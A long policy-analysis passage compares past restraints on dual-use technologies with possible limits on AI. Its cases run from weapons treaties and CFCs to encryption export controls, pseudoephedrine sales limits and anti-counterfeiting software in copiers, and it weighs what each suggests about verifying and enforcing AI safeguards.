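The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, also defines the weapons it bans by their purpose. A laboratory may grow as much of a dangerous bacterium as it needs to develop a vaccine, but a government may not grow it for a weapon. The treaty has 187 members and no formal system for checking that they comply.

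*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares this treaty with four other security agreements. Members of the biological treaty are supposed to send each other yearly reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, and a permanent staff of three supports the process. The OPCW, by comparison, had more than 200 inspectors in 2000.

The Soviet Union took advantage of this. According to Wasil and colleagues, its secret Biopreparat program employed more than 50,000 people from 1973 to 1991. They produced and stockpiled anthrax bacteria, smallpox virus and other pathogens, and prepared some of them for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how large the program was only when two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

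Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification. Inspections would have made a program of that size harder to hide, but they might not have exposed it, because vaccine plants and weapons plants can use much of the same equipment. Amounts are also weaker evidence of purpose in biology than in chemistry, because a small sample of a living organism can grow into a large one.

Governments did try to add inspections. A group of experts began studying possible methods in 1991, and by 2000 negotiators were working on a protocol that might have required companies to report on their operations and admit international inspectors. The effort failed after the United States rejected the protocol in 2001.

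The evidence is mixed on whether commercial interests defeated this security measure, as people sometimes claim. Wasil and colleagues give two explanations. In their history of the treaty, the main American objection is that the inspections would have been too weak, and they quote the US ambassador as saying that a country could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities." In their list of lessons, the objection is that inspectors might have learned companies' secrets. The United States could have held both views, but fixing one problem would have made the other worse, since inspectors with more access would have found more weapons and seen more secrets.

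The drug companies' concern was genuine. Brock noted that a competitor may learn enough from a single sample of a drug to gain an advantage, and that companies feared the publicity of an inspection for biological weapons. But chemical companies had raised similar concerns before their own treaty, and the first seven to be inspected had coped. Brock did not assume that drug companies would do as well, because negotiators had not yet settled how intrusive the biological inspections would be.

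Commercial secrecy probably contributed to the protocol's failure in 2001, but the evidence doesn't show that it was decisive. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, American officials in the chemical negotiations often talked about protecting trade secrets when protecting military secrets was the much greater problem. The same could have been true in 2001.

### The nuclear bargain

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most members promise not to build nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their weapons because they had tested them before 1967. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, applies the same rules to all its members.

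Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of plutonium and enriched uranium. If some is missing, a government may have diverted it to a weapon. Their job is easier than inspecting the chemical industry because a nuclear weapon requires a large, specialized and costly industrial base, and there are relatively few civilian nuclear sites. By comparison, the United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical plants in the early 1990s.

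Nine countries are known or believed to have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five of them to have these weapons. Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. This is a good record for a ban on such a powerful weapon, but the treaty isn't the only reason for it, since some countries were allied with a nuclear power and had less need for a weapon of their own.

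Iran stayed in the treaty and broke its obligations. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed the violations. The agency cannot punish anyone, so it reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its program and accept extensive monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The IAEA initially found that Iran was complying. But the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped honoring the limits.

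Wasil and colleagues conclude from their five cases that verification is essential, and the Soviet program is strong evidence for this. Their cases also suggest that verification is not enough. Defectors and political opponents, not inspectors, exposed the Soviet and Iranian programs. After a violation became known, the response depended on powerful governments. Inspections can also end when relations worsen. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, a treaty with the United States that limited long-range nuclear weapons, and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

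The study is a limited guide to what is feasible because all five agreements it compares are ones that governments reached, so it cannot show how often attempts to reach an agreement fail. It is more useful for understanding what happens to an agreement once it is reached.

Wasil and colleagues also find that successful agreements tend to offer their members benefits. The IAEA helps countries with nuclear energy, and the OPCW supports peaceful uses of chemistry. These benefits give countries a reason to accept inspectors even if they don't want the weapons.

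### How far the comparison with AI holds

The weapons treaties required governments to give up weapons but not the related civilian industries. None required a country to abandon nuclear power, though some countries later did so for other reasons. Chemical companies had already left the weapons business when they endorsed a ban. An AI developer is in a harder position because it often sells the restricted capability to legitimate customers.

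The treaties are good evidence that banning particular uses can cost an industry little, even one worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They are weaker evidence that companies will accept limits on access that make them turn away paying customers. They offer almost no evidence about limits on development, since no one asked chemical companies to stop developing new chemicals.

Governments also gave up weapons that many of them did not much want. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty banning them existed, when many officials thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. It was already destroying its chemical weapons when the Senate voted on the chemical treaty, and Webber described ratification as a way to make other countries do the same. Governments gave up less when they valued the weapons more. The five recognized nuclear powers kept their nuclear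 weapons, and the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty.

This suggests that the prospects for an AI agreement depend on what it would restrict. Governments may see the most capable models as a source of military and economic power, and resist limits on them for the same reason that nuclear powers keep their weapons. An agreement to stop private groups from using chatbots to make a pathogen should be easier to reach, because few governments would lose anything they value.

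Verification is harder for AI. An inspector can count drums of thiodiglycol or weigh uranium, but a thief can copy a model's parameters and leave the original in place. The general purpose criterion also relies on quantity as a clue to purpose. An order for 500 tons of solvent can raise suspicion, but a chatbot conversation has no clear equivalent because an attacker might need only a few answers.

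An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can examine every request, whereas a chemical supplier doesn't know what happens inside a customer's factory. The developer loses this advantage if it publishes the model's parameters.

Some researchers would count hardware instead of software. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for halting training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Inspectors might be able to track chips because they are physical objects and few companies make them. But the same chips can train a model for drug discovery or for weapons design. Counting them could help enforce a limit on development, but would do little to enforce a ban on a particular use.

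The treaties also deal mainly with governments, while much of the concern about AI misuse involves individuals and small groups. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin. Even if the chemical treaty had been in force, its routine inspections would probably have missed the cult, because they focus on declared industrial sites. The treaty does require member states to pass laws that apply to private citizens, so the police can act against such a group if they find it.

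*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found many of the same difficulties. Hatz adds that AI changes faster than institutions can respond, and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI has also had no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima to persuade governments that the danger is real.

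Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, because a policy that failed, or that would not work for AI, can be as instructive as one worth copying. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one work Hatz reviewed, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. An AI agreement that froze the current leader's advantage would probably meet the same objection.

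Hatz's favorable verdict may partly reflect the review's selection of sources. The review included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and a scholar who thought the comparison worthless would have had little reason to write one. Still, not all of these works are optimistic about copying nuclear institutions. Several express doubt that governments could verify a broad ban on military AI, and recommend agreements on specific, well-defined abilities that governments want to limit and inspectors can check. Governments probably do want to limit AI's ability to help build biological weapons. Whether inspectors can check that ability depends on how well developers can recognize a dangerous request and whether they still control the model that receives it.

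## Valuable technologies that were given up, slowed or paused

The weapons treaties cost industry little because companies could keep selling almost everything they already sold. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases where people gave up more. It found technologies that might have been worth billions or trillions of dollars a year, but most of that money would not have gone to whoever built them.

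### Three cases of restraint

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or harm to others. The project gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, and has so far studied three promising ones, which are solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

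The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere so that less sunlight reaches the ground. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, mostly by preventing damage from global warming. Side effects such as lower solar power output might cost up to another $100 billion a year. AI Impacts considers the risks much smaller than those of continued warming, but reports that most climate scientists oppose the idea.

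Opponents have mostly stopped geoengineering at the research stage. Before 2006 the subject was close to taboo, and scientists published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, wrote about it, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Two groups have tried to run outdoor experiments since 2010, but neither succeeded, partly because environmental groups campaigned against them. Governments will not use the technique without evidence that it is safe, and opponents cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to experiment. Some public money does now go to the subject. ARIA, a British government research agency, supported part of the work behind Möller and Young's *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*.

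The United States never banned nuclear power, but building a new plant there became much more expensive. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts blames stricter safety rules, especially ones that changed during construction. Of the reactors begun in the country after 1978, only two, both in Georgia, have been completed.

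AI Impacts estimates the resulting losses by assuming that under better rules nuclear electricity would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Using nuclear power instead of coal for a fifth of US electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, would then save $16 billion a year, about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. But the United States has already replaced much of its coal with natural gas, and using nuclear power instead of gas would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

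Other countries rejected nuclear power more openly. Italians voted against it in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, after Fukushima. Germany also decided to close its plants after Fukushima. One analysis that AI Impacts cites found that closing half of them added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths each year. It put the benefit, from avoided waste and accident risk, at $0.2 billion a year. France, by contrast, gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

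AI may now be weakening this restraint. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the push to power AI is undermining nuclear safety regulation.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them, instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have made covid vaccines available over a month sooner, which would have saved thousands of lives and at least billions of dollars, perhaps trillions. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that put the time saved at one to eight months.

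The history makes these estimates doubtful. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck 2022) shows that preparing a challenge trial took longer than running an ordinary one. Researchers first had to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose. Pfizer and Moderna began enrolling people in their large trials in July 2020 and had results by November, because the virus was spreading quickly. The US National Institutes of Health made a challenge strain as a backup, but it was ready only after regulators had authorized the first vaccines. Johnson & Johnson also funded a strain, but didn't need it after its ordinary trial went smoothly. Only Britain went ahead with a challenge trial, and researchers there infected the first volunteers in early 2021.

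Faster results might not have sped up approval. In October 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration told vaccine makers to collect two months of safety data on half their participants. According to *Clinical trials for accelerating pandemic vaccines* by wwiecek, that rule determined how quickly vaccines were approved. A challenge trial combined with an early, separate safety trial might still have saved time. But the value given up could be anywhere from nothing to trillions of dollars, so this case is the weakest of the three.

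### Who would have earned the money

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes the three cases. The main reason it gives to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. The real temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

A large country that carried out geoengineering alone would pay the whole cost but share the benefits with everyone else. AI Impacts estimates the country's net gain at about $10 billion a year, 1% or less of the worldwide benefit. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. An oil company might gain slightly from a cooler planet, but it would risk a public backlash.

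Vaccines were also worth far more to society than their sellers were paid. According to wwiecek, a dose in 2020 was worth 100 to 1,000 times its price, so the seller received at most 1% of its value. Nuclear power is a less extreme case, because a utility can sell cheaper electricity, but nobody pays the utility for preventing lung disease.

In these cases, most of the benefits would have gone to other people, so those who could have acted had too little reason to. General-purpose AI has nearly the opposite problem, because its developers earn the revenue and outsiders would bear most of the harm.

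AI Impacts noted that the values at stake were large compared with annual funding for AI, which was then about $100 billion. The four big technology companies now plan capital spending of about seven times that amount for 2026, though not all of it is for AI.

### How the restraint worked

AI Impacts gives several explanations for why people held back, and puts the most weight on social norms, especially norms against breaking regulations. If Pfizer had defied regulators by infecting volunteers, it would have suffered more from losing doctors' trust than from a fine, and it might not have survived. Such norms are often local, which helps explain why Italy and France could treat the same technology so differently.

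Scientists have unusual influence while a field is young, because policymakers defer to them and a small community can keep a subject off the agenda. But this influence is fragile, and one respected scientist was enough to break the geoengineering taboo. It is probably too late to make AI research as a whole taboo, because so many people have built careers on it. Norms may work better in a small specialty, such as among virologists deciding whether to publish data that would help a model design a pathogen.

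People blame regulators and research ethics boards for approving something that goes wrong, but hardly anyone blames them for the benefits lost when they refuse something. This makes them good at restraint even when billions of dollars are at stake, but bad at judging whether a restriction does more good than harm. An AI developer that judges its own model has the opposite incentive, because it earns money from the model only by releasing it.

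Limits on using a technology can also slow its development. Until around 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of a plant by a steady percentage. That trend stopped as countries built fewer plants and tried fewer new designs. Engineers learned less about building plants cheaply, and the high costs discouraged further construction. AI Impacts is unsure whether this would happen with AI. A developer barred from selling a model can still study it, use it internally and train a better one.

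Accidents have also led countries to give up technologies, though not in proportion to the damage they caused. Japan's government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, yet the accident led Germany to close all its nuclear power plants.

### CFCs: a profitable way out

Industry gave up chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, even though companies could easily profit from them. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics, and their sales brought in about $1 billion a year. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people. DuPont later said it had held into the early 1980s that further regulation should wait for more research.

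In 1986 DuPont changed its mind and supported international limits. The company credited the science. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, agree that the science mattered, since the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 had made strict American rules likely. But they argue that DuPont also stood to gain:

- CFCs were no longer very profitable. The United States had restricted their use in aerosols in the 1970s, which left manufacturers with too many factories, and real prices stayed flat for more than a decade.
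- DuPont had already identified substitutes, which it expected to sell for five to ten times as much. It had stopped developing them because no customer would pay that price while CFCs were still for sale, so the market depended on governments to restrict CFCs.
- An international rule would also bind European producers. When the United States restricted aerosols alone, its manufacturers had lost an estimated 20% of the global market.

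Customers could afford the substitutes because the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's price. The industry also had fewer than half a dozen major producers, so a few companies could change its position.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. Falkner (2005) calls the original deal partial and in many ways unsatisfactory, and says later developments transformed it. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000 and to help poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty.

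The treaty allowed exemptions for uses that were hard to replace. The EPA's *Exemptions from the Class I Phaseout* lists asthma inhalers that used CFCs as a propellant, along with some agricultural uses of methyl bromide, another chemical that damages ozone. According to the EPA, users seeking an essential-use exemption had to take every economically feasible step to reduce the use and show that existing stocks could not meet the need. Exemptions like these make a restriction better targeted by sparing the most valuable uses.

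Some substitutes appeared only once the ban was approaching. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to manufacturing methods that needed no cleaning, rather than wait for DuPont's replacement. Estimates made before a restriction can therefore exaggerate its cost, because they leave out alternatives that nobody has yet had a reason to develop.

Something similar could happen with AI. A developer with an accurate safety classifier might support a rule requiring its rivals to build one, and a firm that sells safeguards would support it even more strongly. But DuPont could replace a low-profit product with a more profitable one, whereas an AI company that accepted a limit on development would give up its most valuable product and have nothing similar to sell instead.

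### Reprocessing: a ban that few countries copied

Used nuclear fuel contains plutonium, which a chemical process called reprocessing can extract. Power companies can use the plutonium to make new fuel, and governments can use it to make bombs. In 1976 President Gerald Ford told US agencies to delay commercial reprocessing, and in 1977 President Jimmy Carter deferred it indefinitely, although a large reprocessing plant was already under construction at Barnwell, South Carolina. Carter said the country could have "a viable and economic nuclear power program" without reprocessing, according to the text republished by SRS Watch (2024).

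Other countries did not follow. France, Russia, Japan, Britain and India all have facilities capable of commercial reprocessing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025). The United States had some leverage, because a 1978 law allowed nuclear exports only to countries that agreed to get American consent before reprocessing. But its agreement with Western Europe did not meet this condition, and presidents extended the cooperation by executive order until 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008). In 1993 President Bill Clinton said the United States would not itself reprocess plutonium but would honor its commitments to Western Europe and Japan.

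President Ronald Reagan lifted the US ban on commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel in 1981, but the Barnwell plant's owner abandoned the project that same year, convinced that reprocessing was commercially impracticable. No American company does it today, although a congressional committee has called for commercial reprocessing by 2033. The industry had expected uranium to become scarce, which would have made recycled fuel valuable. Since the business proved unattractive, the case provides little evidence about whether a country will give up large profits. It is better evidence that one country's example will not persuade others that want a technology.

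### Pauses in biology

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. Several accidents at government laboratories had alarmed the public that summer, including one that may have exposed workers to live anthrax. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials replaced it with a review of risky proposals. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until his administration had written a stricter policy.

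These pauses were easy to impose because the government funded the work and could stop it by withholding money, without proving that anyone had broken a law. The pauses did not apply to scientists who had other funding, in the United States or abroad. The government has much less control over general-purpose AI because private investors and millions of customers pay for it.

Many countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited human embryo, and since 2015 the US Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm against such pregnancies survived, although one researcher had been able to break it with ordinary laboratory equipment.

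Limits on heritable gene editing also deprive parents of less than it may seem, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. Demand for editing could be much greater if it could safely make children healthier or more intelligent than average, and the limits have not been tested against such demand.

### The cases compared

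| Case | Value forgone | Who would have earned it | Substitute | Visible accident | Who had to agree | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide, on AI Impacts' estimate | Mostly the public; about $10 billion a year for one large country | Cutting emissions, at greater cost | None | Every country able to pay for it | Since 1974, though research has grown since 2006 |
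| Nuclear power | In the US, $16 billion a year compared with coal, almost nothing compared with gas | Utilities and their customers, plus the public through cleaner air | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Each country by itself | Since 1987 in Italy; few new US plants since 1978 |
| Covid challenge trials | Disputed: from nothing to trillions of dollars | Mostly the public | Ordinary trials | None for covid; abuses in older medical research | Companies, regulators and ethics boards | About a year |
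| CFCs | A product worth $1 billion a year | A few chemical companies | Yes, at 5–10 times the price | The ozone hole | A few major producers and most governments | Since 1987 |
| Reprocessing in the US | Probably little | Nuclear fuel companies | New uranium | India's 1974 nuclear test, which used reprocessed plutonium | The US alone | Ban until 1981; no commercial plant since |
| Gain-of-function research | Unknown; mainly knowledge | Few direct earnings | Safer experiments, for some questions | Laboratory accidents in 2014 | US funding agencies | Three years; new halt ordered in 2025 |
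| Embryo editing | Unknown | Fertility clinics | Testing embryos | The 2018 births, after most limits existed | Each country by itself | Ongoing, with one known violation |

None of these cases combines large private profits, the lack of a good substitute and a need for rivals to agree. Where a private company stood to lose an established product, as with CFCs, it had something else to sell. Geoengineering had the largest estimated value, but no company was selling it.

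Restraint also lasted longer when it was profitable or when there was little reason to break it. CFC producers wanted customers to buy the substitutes, and American utilities had no use for expensive plutonium. The gain-of-function pause depended on a decision that the next official could reverse, and lasted only about three years.

### The cases that are missing

AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had successfully resisted, so its collection leaves out failed attempts. The United States, for example, banned alcohol in 1920 but lifted the ban in 1933. It also relaxed its controls on exporting encryption, and record companies never managed to stop people from copying music. The collection therefore shows that people can restrain valuable technologies, but not how often they succeed. Seven successes in ten attempts would be encouraging for efforts to restrict AI, but seven in 700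 would be discouraging.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they abandoned. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs, for example, and gave up most of them. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody built it. Some technologies may have disappeared so early that no record survives.

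But a technology can go unbuilt for reasons other than caution. Maas gives the example of mechanized sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Cost or bureaucratic rivalry ended other projects. Maas finds only a few cases in which governments seem to have held back out of concern about risk, treaties or public opinion.

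The value of an unbuilt technology is also easy to overestimate, because it is never tested. After Reagan lifted the reprocessing ban, the plant's owner decided that the business wasn't worth pursuing. If the ban had stayed in place, people might now describe it as a huge sacrifice.

The restrictions that failed were on things that are easy to make or copy. People can brew alcohol in a basement, and they can copy music or encryption software at almost no cost. A nuclear power plant is easier to restrict because it is expensive and impossible to hide. Advanced AI is similar while a company is training it, because training requires a large data center full of specialized chips. Once someone publishes the model's parameters, other people can copy them as easily as a music file.

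### Which features AI shares with the successes

A narrow restriction on biological misuse resembles the CFC ban in several ways. Only a few companies make the most capable models. Most customers never ask about dangerous viruses, so they would hardly notice the rule, much as most refrigerator buyers hardly noticed the price of the coolant. A fallback model can serve as a substitute when some requests are blocked. A biotechnology firm might find that substitute useless, but trusted access can work like the exemption that let asthma patients keep using CFC inhalers.

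A limit on development shares fewer of these features. Maas says that past restraint was easier when a technology needed years of uncertain work before it earned anything, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks all three conditions are absent or weaker for AI. Developers now sell each generation of models while they work on the next, so a limit would interrupt an existing business. Public dislike may be the most likely of the three to change, and a serious accident could increase it quickly.

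Regulators would also have trouble telling when a company is training an AI model. AI Impacts points out that a data center doing so may look just like one that is updating a search engine, whereas anyone can tell that a company is building a reactor.

Partial success helps less when a single failure can be catastrophic. One factory that illegally makes CFCs damages the ozone layer only a little, and a country that closes half its reactors roughly halves its risk of an accident. AI Impacts warns that AI may be different, because a single powerful system could endanger the whole world. Misuse poses a similar problem, since an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards. Germany could end the risk from its own reactors while France kept running dozens, but restricting its own AI models would not protect it from a pathogen that someone designed with a French one.

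## Controls on commercial products that can be misused

Most restrictions that AI developers have adopted leave the product on sale but are meant to stop a few customers from misusing it. Governments and companies have taken the same approach to encryption software, cold medicine, color copiers and synthetic DNA, with very different results. The United States dropped most of its encryption controls in 2000. A crackdown on the ingredients of methamphetamine had a large effect, but it lasted only months. Copiers and image software have blocked the copying of banknotes for more than 20 years.

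### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. When the US government classed it as a munition in 1954, nearly all the buyers were military. From the 1960s, banks and other companies also wanted encryption to protect wire transfers and shared computers. In the 1970s, IBM engineers and university researchers developed strong methods in public.

Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe how the government responded. Diffie and Landau were not neutral, since Diffie had helped invent one of the new methods and both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on research. An expert committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers, so the government relied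 on export controls instead.

A munitions license covered one product for one named customer and took weeks or months to get. Software companies often sold through resellers and did not know who the final customers were. The law also let officials refuse a license without considering whether the buyer could get the same thing from another country.

Officials tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength, but a system that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a military secret. In 1992 the NSA agreed to approve certain products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could crack it in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 56-bit keys that the government freed in 1998 were about 65,000 times harder to crack. By then customers wanted 128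 bits, which seemed to cost no more.

In 1993 the government had also proposed a substitute, a stronger standard called Clipper with a built-in way for officials to read the messages. Few customers wanted it.

By the late 1990s several things were undermining the controls:

- American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and foreign competitors were happy to sell the security that American products lacked.
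- Software is easy to copy. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote a free email encryption program called PGP, with keys far longer than the rules allowed, and it spread over the internet. A grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press even published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily read, and the government did not object.
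- Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, argued that publishing code was free speech, and won in two federal courts. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules and had the case dismissed as moot. It thereby avoided the risk of losing in the Supreme Court.
- Allies stopped cooperating. In 1998 the United States persuaded 32 other countries to exempt only mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. Then Europeans learned more about an American-led surveillance network that monitored commercial communications, and decided they needed strong encryption to protect themselves from it.

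In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives. Before the full House could vote, the Clinton administration announced that it would make similar changes itself. The new rules took effect in January 2000, and that summer the European Union and the United States dropped most of the remaining license requirements for trade with each other.

Diffie and Landau think U.S. export controls prevented the widespread use of encryption for about 40 of the 50 years they were in force, even inside the United States, where no law limited encryption. Companies often sold Americans the same weak encryption they sold foreigners, because making a separate strong version was expensive and the two versions had to work together. As late as 2000, people encrypted only a tiny fraction of the world's communications. Diffie and Landau also blame technical difficulty and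 a lack of customer demand, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the controls.

The delay also left businesses with weak encryption, which exposed them to criminals and foreign spies. In 1996 a National Research Council panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The panel included many former officials, and 13 of its 16 members had security clearances, so it was not simply repeating the industry's view.

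In 2000, the US government stopped trying to control encryption as a mass-market product but kept controls on the buyers it cared about most. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, but not to countries the United States considered sponsors of terrorism. Stricter rules remained for many sales to foreign governments and for products that protect national communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets.

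### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Illegal laboratories make methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of ordinary cold medicines. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) explains that the supply of these ingredients looks like a good place to intervene because few companies carry out the complex industrial process needed to make them, while making the drug itself is relatively simple.

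In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of ingredients used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the effects. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property crime or violent crime.

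The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and treatment admissions came close to their earlier levels within 18 months. If the reduction in hospital admissions shrank steadily from 50% to nothing over those 18 months, it prevented four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. That is a large benefit from one operation, but the government would have had to keep repeating the operation to maintain it.

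Repeated regulation of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine did have some success. The editorial *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (2003) discusses a study of three western states, which found that new rules in 1989, 1995 and 1997 each sharply reduced hospital admissions related to methamphetamine. A fourth rule failed, which the editorial attributes to poor targeting.

According to Dobkin and colleagues, drug producers responded to each new law by switching to a source that was still unregulated. A 1988 law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine only as bulk powder, so Congress added restrictions on ephedrine tablets in 1993. A 1996 law limited large sales of medicines containing either ingredient but exempted blister packs, and a law in 2000 lowered the limit without ending the exemption. Eventually many producers were using medicine from ordinary pharmacies.

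Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted retail sales of cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, which can be used to make methamphetamine, and a federal law followed. Pharmacies had to keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet and limit how much each customer could buy. Most states also made buyers show identification, and many required a logbook to stop people from evading the limit through repeat purchases. These rules inconvenienced millions of people with colds.

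Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had restrictions with states that did not yet have them. The restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% but domestic production by only about 25%, because they mainly affected small laboratories. The researchers found no rise in the drug's price and no significant change in its use, as measured by workplace and hospital drug tests. Users apparently bought methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico rose at about the same time. Having fewer laboratories was still a benefit, because they are hazardous and produce toxic waste.

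Stricter rules may not do much better. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a law that made pseudoephedrine available only by prescription and found no evidence that it affected methamphetamine prices.

The medical review *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder* is more favorable, crediting the sales limits with reducing methamphetamine use for a few years, before use rose by 195% between 2010 and 2018. The comparison between states is better evidence about cause, because a national decline could have had other causes. But it would miss any effect that was the same in every state, such as a shortage that raised prices nationwide.

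The 1995 operation probably had a larger effect than the pharmacy rules because it reached big suppliers. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* describes it as one of two periods when federal authorities interrupted the flow of chemicals to drug cartels. The pharmacy rules mostly stopped small producers, and larger ones took over their customers.

AI safeguards, like drug controls, are more likely to stop amateurs than experts. Stopping amateur drug makers achieves little, because users do not care who made the drug and can buy it from others. But a terrorist who cannot make a pathogen has no such market to turn to, so stopping amateurs could prevent some attacks.

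Controls on an ingredient also depend on it having no substitute. Midgette and Reuter (2024) cite the wide range of alternative ingredients as one reason synthetic drugs are harder to control than drugs made from plants.

### Banknotes in copiers and image software

Color copiers and scanners let ordinary people counterfeit money. In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of wealthy countries, began studying the problem jointly, according to Currency News. In May 2000 the banks' governors authorized work on a system to stop personal computers and imaging tools from reproducing banknotes.

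The system relies on a digital watermark, a pattern hidden in the artwork of the banknote. A copier or image program with the detection software checks each image for this pattern. If it finds the pattern, it stops and alerts the user, and otherwise it copies the image normally.

The central banks gave the software to manufacturers for free. Adobe included it in Photoshop in October 2003, and a company spokesman said that other image programs and many color copiers already had it, according to GCN (2004). The banks had asked Adobe not to publicize the feature, and confidentiality agreements prevented the US Federal Reserve from revealing how many companies used it. The banks did not tell manufacturers how the software worked, which made it harder for anyone to learn how to defeat it.

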